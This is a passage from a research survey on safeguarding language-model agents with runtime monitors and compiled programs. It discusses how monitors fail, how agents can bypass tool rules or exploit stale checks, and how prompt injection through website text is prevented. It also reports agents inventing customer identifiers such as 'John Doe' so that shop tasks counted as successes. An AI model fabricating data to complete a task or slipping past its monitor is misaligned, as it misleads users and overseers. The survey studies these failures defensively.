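| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Rates of safe completion were at least as low without the checks, so the checks did not cause the low rates. The checks also did not greatly reduce the number of completed tasks. Their clearest drawback was extra computation, since agents with checks used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

Most violations on shop tasks involved invented identifiers. In one run without checks, a customer was reluctant to give personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted these details, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. With GPT-OSS-20B, 93.7 percent of all shop runs contained an invented identifier or a similar fault.

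This figure is hard to reconcile with a check that blocks 94.1 percent of violations. With the policy, a shop run used about 26 calls to GPT-OSS-20B for planning, proposing and checking, so roughly nine were proposals. Even if all nine broke the rules and the check missed each one independently with a probability of 5.9 percent, only about 42 percent of runs would contain a violation. The check probably did not classify most invented identifiers as violations. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to establish where a value came from with a check based only on text. They propose a conventional program that rejects any identifier absent from earlier tool results. Soteria's rules about the origin of data do something similar.

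The check also stopped blocking after three rejections in a row, and the agent then carried out its last proposal. This happened in only 28 runs, and counting them as failures would have changed almost none of the results. A more serious problem was that the agents found no acceptable alternative in nearly 85 percent of interventions.

Dantas and colleagues warn that the finding rests on a single study that nobody has independently replicated. The results from He and colleagues show that low rates of safe completion are not inevitable, although they are not a replication. With Soteria, the four language models completed between 35.1 and 90.4 percent of airline and shop tasks without a violation. Soteria's monitor is a conventional program, and the agent has a plan to return to after the monitor blocks an action.

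Better language models probably explain part of the difference. Even without protection, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 52.0 percent of the airline tasks and 46.5 percent of the shop tasks without a violation. The two studies also counted different things as violations. Separating the effect of the method from that of the language model would require testing Soteria with the two smaller models.

Without protection, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2 percent of Toolathlon tasks if violations are ignored, but with Soteria it completed only 18.6 percent. In the same comparison on airline tasks, completion rose from 64.0 percent to 88.0 percent with Soteria, although the cost per task also rose from $0.32 to about $0.80. Whether a monitor lowers the completion rate therefore depends on whether the agent can find a permitted way to finish the task.

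### The guarantee that remains

Let φ be a safety property of the agent's recorded actions that holds before the agent has acted. Suppose every action must pass through a monitor, which allows it only if φ would still hold after adding it to the record. Then, by induction, φ holds throughout any run. This argument, like the replacement result, requires no assumptions about how the language model chooses its answers, though it does require assumptions about the rest of the system.

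The agent must have no way around the monitor. If one of its tools can run arbitrary commands, the agent may be able to cancel a reservation without calling the cancellation tool, and a rule about that tool will not block the cancellation. It must also be safe for the agent to do nothing when the monitor blocks an action. The delivery robot can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot.

Soteria relies on tools doing what their contracts state. If a tool described as a price lookup also charges the customer's card, the monitor allows the call because a lookup breaks no rule. Soteria compares each result with the tool's postcondition and aborts the task if they do not match, but it cannot undo the charge. Some policy rules also depend on a call's result, so Soteria can finish checking them only after the call and may detect a violation too late to prevent it.

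The situation must not change in a relevant way between the check and the action. The rule about flown tickets requires the agent to check the ticket before cancelling it, but does not limit how long before. An agent could check at 10:00, talk to the customer while the flight departs at 10:05, and cancel at 10:10. The record would satisfy the formula even though the result of the check was out of date. The airline can prevent this by having its reservation system test the ticket and cancel it in one indivisible step.

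A robot cannot keep people out of a hospital corridor the way a program can lock a database record. If the robot drives at one metre per second and takes half a second to react to a new percept, it travels half a metre before it starts to brake. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers another 75 centimetres in that time. The monitor would therefore have to require at least 1.25 metres of clear space, plus the distance they both cover while the robot brakes. Developers have to measure those distances because they cannot derive them from the robot's program.

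## What is gained and lost by removing the language model before deployment

Developers can have a language model write the agent's program before deployment, instead of including the model in the agent and guarding it during operation. The agent is then cheaper to run and easier to check, but it can handle only situations that someone foresaw. Researchers have now tried both approaches on the same tasks.

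### Function calls and invoices

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that turns a description of an office workflow into a fixed program. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, writes functions of 20 to 50 lines, which the system inserts into templates that people have already tested. The first experiment used 400 tasks that required turning an English request into a call to the right function with the right parameters. The fixed programs completed 384 of them, or 96 percent, without calling the language model at runtime.

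The other 16 programs gave wrong results, and an accuracy check caught them before deployment. This check compares a program's output with known answers, so it tests the program but does not prove it correct. Trooskens and colleagues leave formal verification to future work and acknowledge that nobody else has yet adopted their evaluation method. Five of the nine authors work for XY.AI Labs, which builds such systems.

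Generating a program took 9,600 tokens, while asking the language model directly took 552 tokens per request. The program therefore uses fewer tokens in total after about 17 uses, and 57 times fewer over 1,000 uses. This assumes that the workflow stays the same. If the rules changed after every ten uses, requiring a new program each time, the program would take 960 tokens per use, more than a direct request. The program was also faster, with a median time of 4.5 milliseconds instead of 2 seconds, and it always repeated its output exactly. The language model did so only 95 percent of the time, even at temperature zero.

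The second experiment used 5,680 scanned invoices from hundreds of suppliers. It compared a program that uses only text-matching rules, a language model that reads each invoice directly, and a fixed workflow that still calls a language model at runtime for individual fields.

| Method | Key fields correct | Line items correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 ms |
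| Direct language model | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 s |
| Fixed workflow with single calls | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 s |

Key fields include the invoice number, date and total, and line items are the rows for individual goods. The rules failed most often on customer names and amounts of money, getting only about 10 percent right. Removing the language model completely would therefore make the system almost useless for this task. The fixed workflow did at least as well as the direct language model, but its speed advantage is less clear than it looks from the median time, because about one invoice in ten needed retries, which raised the average to 10.3 seconds.

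Such a workflow can still prevent the language model from making the final decision. In an example from Trooskens and colleagues, a language model reads a patient's chart and reports whether the patient has type 2 diabetes and values such as the body mass index. A fixed rule then decides whether the insurer pays for a drug. As with the delivery robot's percepts, a proof about the rule would not show that the report is correct, and checking that the values lie in a plausible range would not catch an invented diagnosis.

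### Programs written for each web task

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Baya, a system that writes a new program for every request. A user might ask it to put the highest-rated headphones under $200 in a shopping cart. Before Baya opens the website, a language model writes a Python program from a documented list of the site's operations. The model also writes tests, which run against a simulated site. A separate process then runs the program on the real site.

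This is runtime use because the deployed agent calls the language model for each request. The tests check the program only against the model's own interpretation of the task. But as in SPA, the model finishes the program before any text from the website can influence it, so a malicious product review cannot add an operation to the program.

Some tasks need a language model while the program runs, such as finding reviewers who complain that the ear cups are too small. Of 627 generated programs, 13 contained a call to a language model, and 11 made that call when run. In those 11 runs, the model could only return a value to the program. In the other 616, no retrieved site content reached a language model.

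Unlike SPA, Baya can revise a failed program up to three times. For each revision, the language model receives the old program and an error message, such as one about a missing quantity, but no text from the site's users.

Chow and colleagues compared Baya with agents that choose one action at a time and look at the result before choosing the next. They used 581 tasks on a shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum and a site for software projects. These are the averages for three language models:

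| Agent | Tasks completed | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 327 s | $0.70 |
| Step by step, with the same list of operations | 66.7% | 87 s | $0.34 |
| Step by step, browser only | 55.1% | 60 s | $0.16 |

Baya's lead over the better step-by-step agent depended heavily on the language model, at 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. The benchmark also suits Baya. The approach cannot handle a request such as "find the email from my boss and do what it says", because the necessary actions are unknown until the agent reads the email. An earlier analysis found no such tasks in the benchmark, and Chow and colleagues excluded the 31 tasks that involve more than one website.

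In a separate test with malicious text on the websites, no attack influenced Baya's actions. Attacks influenced 16.2 percent of runs for the step-by-step agent with the list of operations and 25.5 percent for the browser-only agent, but the attacks achieved their final goal in at most 5.6 percent of runs for any combination of agent, language model and site. Baya doesn't try to prevent attacks that only change a result, such as a seller's text that makes a counterfeit look like the best match.

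The higher cost comes from writing and testing a program that runs only once. If users repeated the same request, Baya could reuse the program, and by the third use it would be cheaper than the better step-by-step agent. The table leaves out the work done by people, who had to write the list of operations for each site by hand and would have to update it whenever the site changed.

### Wrong answers without an error message

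A fixed program needs a way to recognize situations it was not written for. Jaber and Jaber (2026), in *AUTO*, studied what happens when this recognition is poor. Their system, Auto, records a working agent that uses a language model, looks for parts of the agent that always give the same output for the same input, and replaces them with small programs. A guard compares each new input with the recorded ones. If the input resembles those, the program answers. Otherwise, a language model answers, and the system records that answer for the next version of the program.

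Much of the recorded behaviour was consistent enough for the language model to be replaced. Of 560 recorded steps, 87.1 percent gave the same output whenever the input recurred. Sorting support tickets into categories was completely repeatable, but free-text summaries were repeatable only 17.5 percent of the time.

The main experiment used a stream of 300 support tickets in which new kinds of ticket appeared at three points. With a loose guard, the program answered 272 tickets and got 133 (48.9 percent) wrong. It labelled security problems as ordinary software bugs 32 times. The system reported no errors because the guard had classified the tickets as familiar. A tighter guard reduced the share of wrong answers to 28.4 percent (55 of 194).

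The guard compares short sequences of letters. Jaber and Jaber set its threshold so that it sends back about 10 percent of familiar inputs in the loose version and 40 percent in the tight one. This controls how often the system needlessly calls a language model, but it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar tickets pass as familiar. For example, a ticket about fraud can use many of the same words as one about billing.

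In a third run, the system kept the tight guard but fell back on the original agent instead of a general-purpose language model. Processing the stream then cost 6.4 times less than the estimated cost of using the agent for every ticket. The program's answers matched the agent's on 96.9 percent of the 128 previously recorded tickets it answered. That figure excludes its other 125 answers, which were to tickets the agent had never seen. Replacing a language model with a program can also preserve the model's mistakes. More than half of all the program's answers differed from the intended categories, because the original agent knew only three of the six.

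Employees of RightNow AI ran these small experiments on tickets written for the purpose, and the 300 tickets contain only 56 different texts. The 48.9 percent is not an estimate for other systems, but the failure does not depend on Auto's design. For example, if a burst pipe floods the delivery robot's corridor when nobody is in the path and nobody has fallen, R1 applies and the robot drives into the water. AJPF finds no fault, because the robot has no percept for water.

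### Planning by generated code

A fixed program can search for a solution when a new problem arrives, so it does not need a rule for every situation. Some early planning methods called a language model at every step of a search to generate the possible next states. *Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) instead used the model to write two functions once. The successor function lists the possible actions in a state and the state each one leads to. The goal test checks whether a state is a goal. A conventional algorithm, such as breadth-first search, then solves every problem of that type without the language model. This approach solved every problem in four collections with only a few calls to the model.

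Cao, Katz and colleagues, in *Automating Thought of Search*, define exactly what the two functions have to get right. Let f(s, a) be the state to which action a really leads from state s:

- The successor function is sound if everything it lists is real, succ(s) ⊆ {(a, f(s, a))}, and complete if it leaves nothing out, succ(s) ⊇ {(a, f(s, a))}.
- The goal test is sound if it rejects every state that is not a goal, and complete if it accepts every state that is.

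If both functions are sound, every plan that the search finds is a real plan. If both are complete and the search ends without finding a plan, no plan exists. Breadth-first search adds no errors of its own, provided the number of states is finite and it has enough time and memory, so soundness and completeness depend on the generated code. Developers can catch invalid plans from unsound code by checking each plan with a separate validator, but this doesn't recover plans that the search missed because the code was incomplete.

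A bug that Cao and colleagues found shows both problems. In the 24 Game, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic, replacing two numbers with one result at each step, until only 24 is left. Some generated functions kept only the numbers whose values differed from the two just used. From 4, 4, 4 and 6, such a function can multiply 4 by 6 and discard the other two 4s, leaving 24. The search then returns a false solution that uses only two of the four numbers. The function also omits the correct next state, 24, 4 and 4, which leads to a real solution because 24 + 4 − 4 = 24.

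In the original method, an expert read the code and told the language model what was wrong. Cao and colleagues replaced the expert with automated tests on five types of problem. The larger models, all from 2024, needed an average of 2 to 8 calls per problem type and usually produced functions that solved every problem in at least one of five attempts. But passing the tests did not guarantee correct code. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing stones through a maze, one model wrote functions that passed every basic test but solved none of the puzzles. The functions let the player push a stone onto a square that already held another. A simple additional test that no two objects share a square would have caught this error. The researchers therefore also validated every solution.

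More recent work replaces the tests with a proof. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write a program that plans for every problem of a given type, along with a Lean proof that its plans always work. In one problem type, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, where he has to tighten some nuts. Spanners lie along the path, and each breaks after one use. The general plan is to pick up every spanner on the way and use a different one for each nut. The theorem is that for every valid problem, each action in the plan is possible when its turn comes and the last action reaches the goal.

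Lean accepted the proofs for 12 of 13 problem types. The result depends on which problems count as valid. Stein and colleagues had to specify this themselves, along with facts that remain true throughout a plan. A problem with more nuts than spanners, for example, has no solution, so the specification has to exclude it. The proof doesn't cover what the program does if it receives such a problem.

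### Language models that plan directly

One argument for generated code, that language models could not plan reliably themselves, has become much weaker. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with conventional planners on 360 new planning problems of eight types. It also replaced all the names in the problems with random strings, so that the language models could not use the meaning of words such as "truck" or "drive".

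| Planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |

GPT-3.5, an older language model, solved none of the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Scorpion Maidu overall. It solved all 45 spanner problems, compared with 30 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, compared with 31.

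Planning directly with a language model is neither sound nor complete, so each plan was checked with the validator VAL and only valid ones counted. An agent could do the same at runtime and never carry out a plan that breaks the formal rules of the problem. But if the language model finds no valid plan, the agent cannot tell whether one exists. The conventional planner Scorpion Maidu also left 126 problems unsolved, though it had only 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each. Corrêa and colleagues note that conventional planners often need only seconds on a single processor core, while language models use orders of magnitude more energy. There is now little doubt that language models can find plans, so the stronger reasons for removing them are their computing and energy use and the lack of a guarantee.

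### The case for keeping the language model

Nobody can list every situation a robot will meet in a hospital. A bed may block the corridor, or a ward may have moved to another floor. R1 to R3 cover neither case, while a language model trained on text about hospitals may produce a sensible response, such as taking another corridor. Trooskens and colleagues also recommend runtime agents for open-ended tasks whose steps must be discovered during operation.

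Speech is hard to cover with fixed rules, even when the robot needs only a simple fact from it. A patient who wants help might say "I feel faint", "get someone" or "my legs have gone". Developers could write a list of phrases, but the invoice example shows how badly such rules can do even on much more regular text. The robot can instead use a language model only to add the belief f, and R3 then calls for help. This way, the robot benefits from the model without letting it choose actions.

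The environment can also change faster than developers can recheck and release a new program. Suppose the hospital's layout changes at random about once every 30 days, and each update takes 14 days to check and install. The robot's program is out of date whenever the layout has changed in the last 14 days, which is 1 − e^(−14/30), or about 37 percent of the time. If updates took one day, it would be out of date about 3 percent of the time. Faster checking therefore removes much of this argument for using a language model at runtime, except where conditions change within hours.

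Similarly, Chow and colleagues would still prefer a step-by-step agent to their own system for websites that change often, tasks that require exploration before anyone can write a plan, and tasks that involve many websites.

### Safe stops and runtime errors in numbers

A robot with a fixed library can stop and call a member of staff when it detects that no rule fits. Whether this is better than asking a language model depends on how often no rule fits and how often the language model is wrong. Suppose, using invented rates, that the delivery robot makes 10,000 deliveries a year and the library does not cover 2 percent of them, or 200. A language model chooses a wrong action in 0.5 percent of the deliveries the library covers and 5 percent of those it does not.

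If the language model controls every delivery, it makes 9,800 × 0.005 = 49 errors in ordinary deliveries and 200 × 0.05 = 10 in unusual ones. A third robot uses the library for ordinary deliveries and asks the language model only when no rule fits. The table shows the results if the robots recognize every unusual situation, and if they recognize only 90 percent and act wrongly in the remaining 20 deliveries:

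| Robot | All recognized: stops | All recognized: errors | 90% recognized: stops | 90% recognized: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed library | 200 | 0 | 180 | 20 |
| Language model for every delivery | 0 | 59 | 0 | 59 |
| Library first, then language model | 0 | 10 | 0 | 29 |

Using the language model for every delivery is clearly worse than using it only for the unusual ones, because most of its errors occur in deliveries that the library already handles correctly. The harder choice is between stopping and asking the language model when no rule fits. Asking avoids 200 stops but causes 10 errors, so it is worthwhile only if an average error does less harm than 20 stops. This threshold stays the same if the robots recognize only 90 percent of these situations, because both robots make the same 20 errors in the ones they miss.

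If a stop takes ten minutes of a nurse's time, 20 stops take 200 minutes. The language model would be the better choice if a typical error were a wrong turn that took 15 minutes of a porter's time. But if an error could injure a patient, the hospital might not accept that risk, however many stops the model avoided. A monitor could block the most dangerous actions, but only those that its rules describe.

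Stopping can do harm too. If one stop in 50 delays medicine that a patient urgently needs, the fixed library causes four such delays a year. If one in ten of the language model's errors hurts somebody, using the model at runtime causes one injury a year. With these numbers, the robot that stops could be more dangerous, even though model checking can prove that it always stops when no rule fits.

The hospital would also have to measure the language model's error rate in unusual situations, which are rare by definition. If it observed 10 errors in 200 such deliveries, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2.4 to 9 percent. The break-even point could then be between 11 and 41 stops per error, so a full year of deliveries would not settle the choice if the hospital thought an error was about as bad as 20 stops.
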